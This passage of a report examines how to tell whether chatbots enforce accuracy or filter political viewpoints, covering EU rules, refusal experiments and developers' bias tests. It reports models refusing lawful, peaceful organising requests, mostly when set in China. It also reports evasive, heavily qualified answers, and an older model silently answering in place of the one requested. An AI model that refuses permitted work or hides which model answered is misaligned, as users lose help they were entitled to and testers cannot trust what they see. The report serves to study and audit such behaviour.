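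Companies that sign the EU's code of conduct on disinformation choose from commitments such as working with fact-checkers and cutting off advertising revenue from sites that spread disinformation. The code began as purely voluntary, but since July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has used it as a benchmark for whether large services are meeting their DSA duties. Companies can still decline its commitments. X left the code in 2023, and Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it wouldn't add fact-checks to its search results. But the DSA's preamble allows the Commission to take an unexplained refusal into account when it decides whether a company has broken the law.

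EU legislators adopted the DSA weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the law does not fit chatbots well. It applies to AI features inside the large services it already covers, such as written answers in Google Search or Bing, and Grok on X. In May 2024, the European Commission demanded documents from Microsoft about the risk of false answers from Bing's AI features. In January 2026, it opened an investigation into Grok on X, mainly over sexualised images of real people rather than false claims.

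A stand-alone chatbot has these duties only if it counts as a very large platform or search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. The European Commission began considering whether to classify ChatGPT as a search engine. ChatGPT fits that category when it searches the web, but less clearly when it answers without searching.

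The European Commission's 2024 guidance on elections is the closest thing to an accuracy rule for chatbots. It recommends that large services base AI-written election information on reliable sources where possible, warn users about errors and direct them to authoritative information. An electoral authority is an excellent source for the date of a vote or the documents a voter needs, but it can't settle whether a candidate's minimum-wage policy would put young people out of work. A company that is unsure which questions an authoritative source can settle might prefer to have its chatbot refuse the whole subject, as Google did with Gemini.

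The company first assesses its own risks. An independent auditor then reviews its work. The European Commission can also investigate, and EU courts can review its decisions. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers, not for disinformation.

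When a platform removes a user's post, the user can demand reasons and appeal, which gives dissenters more procedural protection than anything in the FTC's proposal. These rights help much less when a chatbot leaves out an argument, because the user has no removed post to appeal.

#### The charge of censorship

The Republican-led House Judiciary Committee, which also published the Facebook emails, accuses the EU of using the DSA to suppress lawful opinion, including in the United States. In a July 2025 staff report, the committee described a closed workshop where the European Commission gave companies an invented post containing the words "we need to take back our country" as an example of illegal hate speech. In a second report, published in February 2026, it argued that TikTok changed its worldwide rules, including those on misinformation, to comply with the DSA.

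There is also public evidence of pressure. In August 2024, Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the DSA, wrote to Musk before Musk's live interview with Trump on X to remind him of his legal duties on harmful content. The European Commission said afterwards that Breton hadn't agreed the letter's timing or wording with its president or the other commissioners.

The European Commission rejects the censorship charge. It says that free expression is a fundamental right in the EU, that the DSA does not require companies to remove lawful content, and that platforms make more than 99% of their moderation decisions on their own initiative, under their own terms of service.

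The reply is right about the text of the law, but the 99% figure doesn't rebut the committee's complaint that fear of fines shapes those terms of service. Facebook's emails show that a company can remove more than it needs to without being ordered to. But the workshop example concerned hate speech, and the committee's evidence is mostly about social media posts, so it is weak evidence that the EU has changed what chatbots write about contested claims. The committee's argument would apply equally to an American company that altered its chatbot because of an unfinished FTC statement.

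### Enforcing a rule without settling the argument

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company advertises a chatbot that "reflects all the evidence", while its system prompt tells the model to leave out studies that find job losses after a minimum-wage rise. Officials could act under each rule without deciding what minimum wages do to jobs, but each rule also gives them an opening to decide it:

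| Rule | What an official can establish without a verdict | What would need a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| US purchasing rules | The vendor didn't disclose the instruction | The model's conclusion about jobs isn't "truthful" |
| FTC proposal | The instruction contradicts the advertising | The answers are "distorted", though no instruction exists |
| DSA | The company never assessed how its AI answers affect elections | The answers are disinformation, and the company should have reduced it |

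Under its theory, the FTC has to make fewer judgements about the world when there is a written instruction than when there isn't. Without one, the agency would have to say what the facts were to show that a developer had trained a model to correct injustices "in the facts". This is easy if the question is who signed the Declaration of Independence, but not if it is why two groups have different average incomes. Auditors face a similar problem under the DSA. They can confirm that a company carried out an assessment, but to judge whether the company did enough about disinformation, someone eventually has to say which claims are disinformation.

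The FTC's proposal makes repairing drift especially awkward. A developer might find that its reward model scores left-leaning statements higher, as Fulay and colleagues found in their experiments, and retrain it to score both sides equally. The developer would call this a correction, but a critic who thinks the original scores reflected the evidence could call it ideological steering, and the change would be deliberate either way. PPC Land notes that the proposal doesn't define where routine safety training ends and prohibited steering begins. Because the FTC treats errors caused by the technology's limits more leniently than deliberate changes, a cautious company might decide not to look for a lean at all.

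## How can a tester tell accuracy enforcement from viewpoint enforcement?

A company or outsider checking for a political lean will probably start by counting refusals, which is easy, but the counts are hard to interpret. Suppose a tool blocks 30% of right-leaning statements and 20% of left-leaning ones. The tool may apply a stricter standard to right-leaning statements, or those statements may have contained more falsehoods. The same ambiguity made the Twitter suspensions hard to interpret. A model that refuses many political requests may also refuse just as many requests on other topics, in which case the refusals don't show political filtering.

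Liu and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared how four Chinese and four American models responded to 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as rigging elections, and 58 similarly harmful requests on other subjects, such as hacking. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. This is weak evidence of political filtering, because about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least as large. When the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini, the two most permissive American models, the difference fell to −0.9 points.

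### Varying truth and side separately

A tester can avoid much of this trouble by choosing the statements, so that truth and political side vary independently. Experimenters call this a crossed design. In 2021, for example, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares estimates for the US Congress, estimated the effects of a $15 federal minimum wage. Two of its figures suit opposite sides:

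| | Suits the left | Suits the right |
|---|---|---|
| True | The CBO estimated that it would lift 900,000 people out of poverty | The CBO estimated that it would cost 1.4 million jobs |
| False | The CBO estimated that it would lift 9 million people out of poverty | The CBO estimated that it would cost 14 million jobs |
| Contested | It would do more good than harm | It would do more harm than good |

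Both false statements multiply the real figure by ten, so neither side's error is cruder than the other's. The tester writes hundreds of sets like this on many subjects, puts them to the tool, and counts how often it blocks each kind. Suppose these are the results:

| | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements blocked | 80% | 82% | 2 points |
| True statements blocked | 5% | 25% | 20 points |

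The accuracy effect is the average block rate for false statements minus the average for true ones, or 81% − 15% = 66 points. The viewpoint effect is the average for right-leaning statements minus the average for left-leaning ones, or 53.5% − 42.5% = 11 points. The tool therefore enforces accuracy but also blocks right-leaning statements more often. A tester should report the viewpoint gap separately for false and true statements, because the 11-point average combines a small gap for false statements with a much larger one for true statements. The operator could truthfully advertise that the tool blocks four in five false statements from either side, even though it also blocks a quarter of true right-leaning statements.

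The tool also seems to be worse at telling true from false on the right. If it judged both sides equally well and only had a stricter threshold for the right, blocking 25% of the right's true statements would mean blocking about 97% of its false ones, assuming the tool's scores follow bell curves. It blocked only 82%. A reference corpus with few of the documents that right-leaning writers cite could cause this.

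Other results would point elsewhere:

| False statements blocked (left / right) | True statements blocked (left / right) | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 80% | 5% / 5% | The tool checks truth evenly |
| 40% / 80% | 5% / 5% | It lets many of the left's falsehoods through |
| 20% / 80% | 20% / 80% | It reacts to the position and ignores truth |
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | It reacts to the subject, or blocks at random |

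The 40% / 80% pattern is easy to overlook because no true statements are lost. It is the statistical equivalent of checking the arithmetic only in one side's percentages.

Contested statements need separate treatment because evidence can't justify blocking either side's version as false. If the tool blocks one side much more often than the other, it is filtering by viewpoint, even if it handles true and false statements perfectly. If it blocks 60% of both sides' statements, it is suppressing the subject, as Google did when it restricted Gemini's answers about elections. A tester can't tell from any of these patterns whether the tool was repurposed or drifted.

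### Labels and numbers

Mistaken labels alone can create an apparent viewpoint gap. Suppose a fair tool blocks 5% of true statements and 82% of false ones, whichever side they suit. If 26% of the right-leaning statements labelled "true" were actually false, the tester would record a block rate of 25% for them instead of 5%, and wrongly conclude that the tool was biased. Fresh labellers would probably notice this many errors, since they should find about 13 false statements in a random sample of 50 of those statements.

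It helps to choose statements that can be checked against a document, such as those about a published estimate, a vote or a quotation, and to make the false versions by editing the true ones. Xiao and Mayer did this with their altered Reuters stories. The labeller then only has to compare each statement with its source, and can do so before anyone runs the tool. This works less well for claims about causes, because the labeller has to weigh evidence and may be biased in doing so.

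For those, the tester can recruit labellers from both sides and analyse the results twice, once with each group's labels. Mosleh and colleagues used ratings by Republicans alone in this way. If a gap against the right appears with both sets of labels, the labellers' politics are unlikely to explain it. Statements on which the groups disagree can go in the contested row. This has the same drawback as in Community Notes, since one side can move a well-established fact into that row by rejecting it. The tester should therefore publish those statements and show the results with and without them. People from both sides should also confirm which side each statement suits, because the tester's guess may be wrong.

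How many statements are enough? A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, with a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. For two block rates p and q, the number of statements needed on each side is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

where 7.85 comes from the two chosen percentages.

| Gap to detect | Statements per side |
|---|---|
| 5% against 25% | About 50 |
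| 5% against 10% | About 430 |
| 80% against 85% | About 900 |

Detecting a 5-point gap therefore takes about nine times as many true statements as detecting the 20-point gap in the example. It takes twice that many false statements, because their block rates vary more by chance. To show that the gap is 5 points wider among true statements than among false ones, the tester would need about 1,440 of each of the four kinds. Careful pairing can reduce these numbers. Asking the same question 100 times doesn't help much, because the result is precise only for that question. Liu and colleagues had 864 political answers from the four Chinese models in their main experiment, but calculated most of the margins of error as if they had 18 independent observations, one for each topic.

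### Changing only the country

That experiment, from September 2026, was a matched-pair test that varied several things at once. It covered ten models: four American (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), four Chinese (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) and two small open models (Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B).

Each request came from someone describing themselves as an ordinary citizen who wanted help with something lawful and peaceful. Half of the political requests were for help organising other people, for instance in a protest, petition drive or boycott. The other half were for help with solitary work, such as writing an opinion piece. Half supported a government policy and half opposed it. The researchers then set every request in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place, changing only the names of two cities and the government. With 18 topics,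 this made 216 political requests, which averaged about 55 words in every setting. These are the refusal rates in English:

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave a practical plan for a petition in Canada. When Liu and colleagues changed the cities to Chinese ones, Kimi declined and directed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain a 62-point difference between otherwise identical requests, and the results for invented places show that unfamiliar city names alone didn't cause it.

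Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The experiment separates the two. These are the Chinese models' refusal rates, averaged over all three settings:

| | Supports the government | Opposes the government |
|---|---|---|
| Express an opinion | 23.6% | 41.7% |
| Organise others | 53.7% | 65.7% |

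On average, asking for help with organising raised the refusal rate by 27 percentage points, and opposing the government raised it by 15. The models refused even requests to organise people in support of the government more than half the time. A tester who compared only pro-government with anti-government requests would have found the effect of viewpoint but missed the larger effect of asking for help with organising.

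To check whether the models were more likely to refuse any request to organise something, the study included 12 apolitical requests, such as a charity book drive for a public library. Organising raised refusals of these by about 8 points, and the increase was about 19 points larger for the political requests. The probability that chance alone would produce such a difference is about 4% if the topics are treated as the independent observations, but 26% if the four models are. Four models is a very small sample, and 12 apolitical requests is also small. The evidence for an effect of the country is much stronger.

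Liu and colleagues also asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three of the four recognised 95% of the solitary tasks as not mobilising anyone, yet in the main experiment they refused about a fifth of the tasks they had classified this way. Inability to recognise the distinction therefore can't explain those refusals, though the comparison is a little loose because the classification was in Chinese and the refusals were in English. Doubao often wouldn't classify requests about organising in China.

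#### What the country comparison leaves open

Like Pan and Xu, the researchers don't claim that Chinese regulation caused the pattern, because their experiment can't separate the effect of regulation from the effects of the models' training text, tuning and company policies.

The choice of countries also leaves a gap, because all the real foreign settings were democracies. A model that refused because protest is dangerous in China would therefore produce much the same results as one that protected the Chinese government in particular. American models, which have no obvious reason to protect that government, still refused 23% of the requests set in China. If they did so out of ordinary caution about the user's safety, about 39 percentage points of the Chinese models' 62% refusal rate remain unexplained. Including Vietnam or Belarus would have tested this directly. Caution would be a plausible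 explanation if a Chinese model refused to help with a petition in Minsk, but less plausible if it helped there and refused in Wuhan.

The experiment also does not vary whether the content is true. An opinion piece about a pension plan is neither true nor false, so these results, like those of the Oversight Board's study, show filtering by country and type of activity but not whether an accuracy tool caused it.

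### Developers' own tests

Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political bias in late 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair approaching a topic from opposite sides. Some requests ask the model to argue a case or write a persuasive essay, and others ask it to evaluate evidence or tell a joke. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic released the test as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

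Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. The main measure, even-handedness, compares the depth, engagement and strength of evidence in the two answers. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic treated the top four as similar. It ran Claude with its public system prompt but GPT-5 and Gemini without one, and acknowledged that such prompts can make an appreciable difference, so the ranking doesn't compare the products under equal conditions.

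Scores have risen since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for its predecessor. Most of the improvement came from requests to persuade the user and from humorous stories that argue a political position. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. In October 2026, Anthropic reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

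The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, found no statement of how many pairs the 99% figure was based on or which grader scored them. It ran its own 36 pairs, and a judge from outside Anthropic passed Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 34 to 36 of them. This is mild support at best, because even 36 out of 36 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 8%.

New models all score 98 or 99% on this test, so it can no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic also published the requests so that others could rerun the test, which means later models may have been trained on them. Nothing suggests that Anthropic trained on them deliberately. Testing the models on new pairs of requests about the same topics would easily show whether this exposure raised their scores.

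The tester's requests may also differ from what people usually ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations in the company's consumer app touched on politics, policy or social issues. About 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Users more often asked, for example, where candidates stood on an issue. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still describe one party's candidates less accurately.

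#### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that uses about 500 questions on 100 topics instead of matched pairs. The five questions on each topic range from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another without good reason, and refusing without good reason.

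The older models scored worst, at 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. The models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and more on angrily worded ones, where liberal questions had a larger effect than conservative ones.

That asymmetry is hard to interpret because the questions aren't mirror images. On immigration, the angry liberal question is why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die, and the angry conservative one is why the army isn't defending a country under invasion. The models may have responded to the politics, or to the first question being an accusation and the second a policy proposal.

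OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers presumably concern nonpolitical subjects such as recipes, homework and code. If politics made up the same share of ChatGPT's traffic as it does of Claude's, the figure would equal just under 0.2% of political answers, which is still low. However, GPT-5 Thinking applied OpenAI's own definition of bias, and the evaluation left out web search, where the choice of sources matters most.

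No 2026 edition of this test seems to have appeared. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes chapters on health, hallucinations and resistance to manipulation, but no heading in its first nine chapters mentions political bias.

### When the evidence is lopsided

Equal treatment can conflict with accuracy. Anthropic's grader compares the strength of evidence in the two answers, and some of the requests are for research that supports a position. If a hundred good studies support one position and two weak ones support the other, honest answers will differ in the strength of their evidence.

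Suppose the evidence is this lopsided on 15 of the 150 topics. If the grader applied the rule literally, a model that reported the evidence faithfully would fail every pair on those topics and score at most 90%. To reach 99%, it would have to overstate the weaker case or understate the stronger one. Hagendorff's objection to political neutrality is strong here.

In practice the conflict may be smaller. Many of the requests are for persuasive writing, and a model can write a lively essay for a weak case without inventing evidence. Most political topics also involve questions of value that no study can settle. A sensible grader may also make allowances for lopsided topics. A tester therefore can't tell from a score of 99% alone whether the test has few such topics, the grader is lenient about them, or the model is inflating weak cases.

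OpenAI's rule avoids part of this problem by penalising one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". But a language model then has to classify viewpoints as legitimate or not, and the final score doesn't show how it did so.

A cleaner solution is to sort the questions into settled and contested before the test. The tester then scores accuracy on the settled questions, where the model should treat true and false statements differently, and equal treatment on the contested ones. A company could still move awkward topics from one group to the other to improve its score, but publishing the sorting with the results would at least let critics redo it.

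### Finding the part responsible

Once a tester has found a gap, the next step is to change one part of the product at a time and repeat the test. In the invented example, the tool blocked 25% of the right's true statements and 5% of the left's. Suppose the tester then gets these results:

| Set-up | True left-leaning blocked | True right-leaning blocked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product as sold | 5% | 25% | 20 points |
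| Guard classifier off | 5% | 24% | 19 points |
| System prompt removed | 4% | 23% | 19 points |
| Different reference corpus | 6% | 9% | 3 points |

The corpus accounts for nearly all of the gap. If the new corpus had reversed the gap instead, that would have shown that the check follows whatever documents it gets, as in the example of the business association and the trade union. Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on a large commercial chatbot.

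Changing one part at a time can mislead a tester when two parts block the same statements. If the classifier and the grounding check both reject a claim about job losses, the claim stays blocked when either one is switched off, and a careless tester would conclude that neither part blocks it. Running each part on its own avoids this mistake.

#### With and without search

If a gap between the sides disappears when the tester switches search off, the likely cause is the sources or how the model uses them. If the gap remains, the next places to look are the model's training, the system prompt or a classifier. But switching search off also makes the chatbot less accurate in general. In Suzgun and colleagues' February test, accuracy on that day's news fell by more than 30 points. The tester should therefore compare the gap with and without search, rather than the overall scores, and use questions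 that the model can answer from memory.

#### The bare model and the product

A tester can also run the model without a system prompt through the developer interface and compare it with the consumer app. Anthropic's system card reports even-handedness with and without the app's system prompt. Without a prompt, Mythos 5.1 was more even-handed than Mythos 5 by more than three points. With the app's prompt, which includes an instruction to be even-handed, Fable 5.1 performed about as well as earlier models, including Fable 5. The prompt had presumably been masking most of the older model's unevenness. App users would have noticed little improvement, but a business that built its own product on the model without that prompt would have got more even-handed answers.

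A tester also has to know which model answered, because Anthropic's apps redirect some flagged requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how this complicated testing Claude Fable 5. In Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, a separate log recorded that the older Opus 4.8 had answered instead, but the answer didn't mention the switch. Through the developer interface, the same flag produced a refusal unless the tester had set up another model to answer. A tester who ignored this in a political test could attribute Opus 4.8's answer to Fable 5, or count a classifier's decision as the model's. Testers should record flags, substitutions and the model's own refusals separately.

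#### Another language

Outside testers can easily ask the same question in another language, but they will find it harder to attribute a difference in the answers to one part of the system. Waight and colleagues' comparisons of Chinese and English answers have this limitation.

Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese with the Chinese models. Asking for help with organising had nearly the same effect as in English. But the difference between requests set in China and requests set in a foreign democracy fell from 62 points to 18. On that evidence alone, the models seem much less protective of China when they write in Chinese, which would be odd.

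Part of the explanation is that about 22% of the political answers in Chinese gave heavily qualified or partial help without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. When the researchers counted these as failures to help, the difference between the settings in Chinese rose from 18 to 32 points. It was still much smaller than in English, so some of the change remains unexplained. A tester who counted only refusals would have missed nearly half of the gap in Chinese.

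### Judges and wording

All three research teams used language models to grade thousands of answers, because hiring people to do it would have been too expensive. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But two models trained on much of the same text may also make the same errors, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. Uscinski raised the same problem with agreement between fact-checkers.

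The scores also can't support fine distinctions between models, because the two graders disagreed about 8% of the pairs and only three points separated the top four models. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 regraded 250 requests. The graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A grader that does this will miss evasion, the easiest way for a model to avoid an unwelcome view.

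Liu and colleagues checked their AI graders more thoroughly. After a further automated review of disputed answers, the difference between China and the foreign democracies rose from 59 to 62 points. In a sample of 480 answers graded by people, it was 56 points. The choice of grader therefore changed the result by several points, which was too little to affect the conclusion but might have erased a 5-point difference.

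Testers can also check the judge for bias. They might take 200 balanced answers, delete the best left-wing argument from half of them and the best right-wing argument from the rest, and count how many answers in each group the judge marks down. A judge that marks down 70% of the answers missing a left-wing argument and 45% of those missing a right-wing one is biased, and that bias will affect its ratings of a chatbot.

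Wording can also produce a false gap. A classifier may react to a term such as "illegal aliens" or "racist" rather than to the claim that contains it. Liu and colleagues avoided this by changing only names, but swapping one city for another doesn't turn a left-wing statement into a right-wing one. A tester can instead write each statement in several ways, with people from both sides supplying wordings they would use themselves. If rewording the same claim moves its block rate by ten points, a five-point difference between the parties on a handful of claims is very weak evidence of viewpoint enforcement.

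### Measuring what an answer leaves out

Silent omission defeats nearly all of these counts, because the answer needn't contain a falsehood or a refusal.

To catch this, a tester needs a list of what a good answer should include, written before the test by informed people from both sides. The tester then asks the same question many times, in varied wording, and counts how often each point appears. Suppose a chatbot answers "What happens when the minimum wage rises?" 200 times:

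| Point on the list | Share of answers that include it |
|---|---|
| Most low-paid workers earn more | 94% |
| Some studies find little or no job loss | 90% |
| The effect depends on the size of the rise | 71% |
| Some studies find job losses among young workers | 36% |

The refusal rate is zero and a fact-checker would find nothing to correct, yet nearly two thirds of users wouldn't learn that the losses are possible.

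The people who write the list of points should also agree roughly how important each one is, because a result from one small study deserves less space than a result from thirty. Comparing several chatbots gives a rough baseline, but they may all omit the same point.

The tester can narrow down the cause by asking a follow-up question about whether any studies find job losses among young workers. If the chatbot describes them accurately, it had the information and left it out. If it can't, the studies may be missing from its training text or search results. This would help with the problem Pan and Xu faced, where an inaccurate answer about a dissident could have come from censorship or ignorance. The test isn't conclusive, because the more direct question may prompt a search that the original question didn't.

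The developers' own tests only partly separate accuracy enforcement from viewpoint enforcement. OpenAI's measure of one-sided coverage comes closest, and one-sided coverage was among its models' most common lapses, along with stating opinions and amplifying the user's slant. But the grader has to spot omissions without a published list of points for each question. Anthropic separately measures whether an answer acknowledges opposing views, partly by looking for words such as "however", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35% of its answers. An answer can pass this test by mentioning a weak objection and omitting a strong one.

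A tester can ask a chatbot to answer a question in ten sentences, then five, then two, so that it has to drop points at each step. By repeating this on fifty topics, the tester can see whether the chatbot regularly drops one side's points first.

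## What must an operator disclose and keep separate for an audit to work?

A tester who sees only a chatbot's answers can show that it drops one side's arguments, but usually can't show why. An outsider generally can't switch off a company's guard classifier, swap its reference corpus, test last month's version after the operator has replaced it, or read the email asking for a change. The operator's records could fill most of these gaps if the operator kept them in a usable form and let others read them.

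### What developers disclose now

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The drop probably overstates the decline in transparency, because the team added companies, made several indicators stricter and kept only nine unchanged.

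The index covers little about truth checking. It has indicators for the system prompt and for permitted and prohibited behaviour, but none for the sites that a chatbot's search prefers or blocks. The 2025 edition also replaced earlier indicators on whether developers justify enforcement decisions and allow appeals. Developers earn points for disclosure rather than good practice. According to Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, a developer can earn the point on protecting good-faith researchers from lawsuits by disclosing that it has no such policy. Alibaba, whose Qwen team makes Qwen3Guard, scored zero on that indicator and on those for its system prompt and permitted behaviour.

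The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses newer evidence (up to 3 June 2026), found that of nine developers, only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their deployed products, and only Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed specifications of how their models should behave. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to send the EU's AI Office, but not the public, a report containing the system prompt and the topics that the model should refuse. OpenAI and Google have signed but don't publish their prompts, so they seem to object more to publication than to inspection.

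### Prompts, rules and source lists with dates

A published prompt is much more useful with its edit history. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) traces xAI's edits to one of Grok's prompts over a week in July 2025. On 9 July, xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from well-substantiated but politically incorrect claims. On 12 July, it added a similar line. On 15 July, it added that answers must come from Grok's independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. With this history, a tester who noticed different answers on 13 July could start by checking the 12 July edit.

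An operator also has to keep its published prompt history current. When the Future of Life Institute checked in mid-2026, xAI had last updated its public collection of prompts in December 2025. An outsider couldn't tell whether the prompts had stayed the same for six months or the collection was out of date.

A prompt can also show how a company wants its chatbot to handle a dispute that involves the company. Willison (2026) quotes the passage in Claude Opus 5's prompt about the export controls on Anthropic's models. The passage requires Claude to confirm the suspension, treat the controls like any other political topic, and point to a linked statement for anything further. Readers can judge whether these instructions are fair without testing the model.

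Publishing a prompt takes almost no effort because the text already exists, but the prompt covers only part of the product. Anthropic's published versions leave out the descriptions of the model's tools and don't apply to the products that business customers build.

Policy text and source lists need the same treatment. OpenAI issued six dated versions of its Model Spec between May 2024 and December 2025, so anyone can compare the wording. Wikipedia's list of sources also links ratings to the discussions behind them. A company that published its block list would face more complaints from publishers, and perhaps lawsuits, even if its decisions were sound.

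Disclosure can help manipulators, which is the usual objection to it. Neumann and colleagues accept that secrecy can help prevent prompt injection and stop users from getting around safeguards. But how much disclosure helps an attacker depends on what the operator discloses. Reading the rule "Flag any answer that misstates the legal minimum wage" won't help anyone get a false figure past the classifier, but reading a list of exact keywords would, because people could misspell them. An operator could therefore publish the rules and the reasons for them, and give the keywords and thresholds only to an auditor. Wan and colleagues make a similar argument about the theft of models, pointing out that eight of the 13 developers describe their protections at a level of detail that should weaken security little or not at all.

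The objection to disclosure is stronger for source lists, because a propagandist who finds their site on the list can open another under a new name. But a publisher can often discover that it has been blocked by asking the chatbot questions that only the publisher's pages answer. Secrecy therefore slows a determined propagandist only slightly, and it keeps an honest local newspaper from learning that it should appeal.

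### A reason for every blocked answer

When an operator withholds an answer, it could send the user a short reason code: false, harmful or off-limits. A grounding check needs a fourth code, "no support in our documents", because it can't establish that a statement is false. Sending these codes would take little extra work because much of the necessary data already exists. AWS's software records which check blocked an answer, and DeepSeek's filter returns the number of the rule the answer broke.

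The EU already requires something like this for social media posts, online shop listings and other material users put on platforms. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a user's content must send the user a "statement of reasons" that gives the facts, the rule, why the content falls under it, whether software made the decision, and how to challenge the decision. Platforms must also send a version without personal data to a public database. *Automated Transparency* (2024), an early legal and empirical analysis, called the database revolutionary compared with audits and companies' own reports, because outsiders can analyse something close to raw data. The database listed more than 4.7 billion statements by 16 November 2026.

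The statements are disappointing. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, drew one statement from each of 25 platforms and checked whether a stranger could use it to understand and question the decision. In 18 of them, or 24 on a stricter reading, no free text explained why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the required facts field with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another admitted that it had copied in a date so that the statement would upload. The best statement concerned a browser extension removed for requesting two permissions that it didn't use. It named both permissions, which gave the developer something specific to dispute.

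None of the 25 statements gave a route for appeal, partly because the database form has no field for one, though the user's own copy must include it. The sample is small, 23 of the statements came from one day, and a language model graded them before Brandes checked the grades. The result still fits earlier work. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) cites research in which social media platforms formally complied but left out many informative optional details. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes how Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their own transparency reports but no fully automated decisions in the database.

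The database's design may be partly to blame, along with the platforms. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) found that its categories overlap and fit platforms' own rules poorly, and a moderator who can't find the right category will pick a vague one. The paper's evidence is tentative because its classifier agreed only modestly with a single human annotator. For chatbots, the finding supports using a few codes that don't overlap and attaching each one to the exact sentence that caused the block.

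An operator can also misuse a clearly defined code, for example by coding unwelcome opinions as "false". An auditor could catch this by checking a random sample of the answers coded "false". If 70 of 200 contain only opinions, or claims that no evidence contradicts, the operator is using the code for something other than accuracy.

### Separate classifiers and separate owners

Suppose an operator uses a single classifier to block both party-political endorsements and false statements, and a tester finds that it blocks more true statements from the right than from the left. The operator can reply that the extra blocked statements sounded like endorsements, and no outsider can check this. If a separate classifier handled accuracy, the tester could run the crossed design on it alone. A gap on true statements would then be a defect, because the ban on endorsements could not explain it.

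Existing products differ a lot in how they separate truth checking from viewpoint filtering. Qwen3Guard and DeepSeek's filter each mix accuracy and politics in one classifier. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails has separate settings for denied topics and the grounding check, but the same employee can set both. Many newspapers, by contrast, put news and opinion under different editors.

Two classifiers cost more to build and run than one, and small operators may not be able to afford two teams. The classifiers can disagree, for example when the accuracy check passes a true sentence that the topic rule forbids. The operator can still block the sentence, as long as the log records that it passed the accuracy check and the user sees "off-limits" instead of "false". An auditor can use these disagreements to find answers that the operator withheld for reasons other than inaccuracy.

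Separating accuracy rules from topic rules does little if the same people write both. If a manager wants to suppress criticism of a minimum-wage rise but can't get a topic rule approved, they could ask a friendly colleague to drop studies that support the criticism from the reference corpus. Different job titles won't prevent this, so the owner of the accuracy rules needs a different manager, and someone outside the team should approve changes.

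Approval by a second person would at least have ensured that someone else saw the line about Musk and Trump that one xAI employee added to Grok's prompt. NewsGuard and Wikipedia's editors already use a similar step when they rate publishers. Waiting for approval delays changes, which matters if a chatbot is recommending a dangerous dose of medicine. An operator could allow emergency changes that lapse after three days unless a second person approves them. Approval can easily become a formality, so the approver should see results from the same matched pairs before and after the change, as well as the new wording.

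### Verdicts that expire, and appeals

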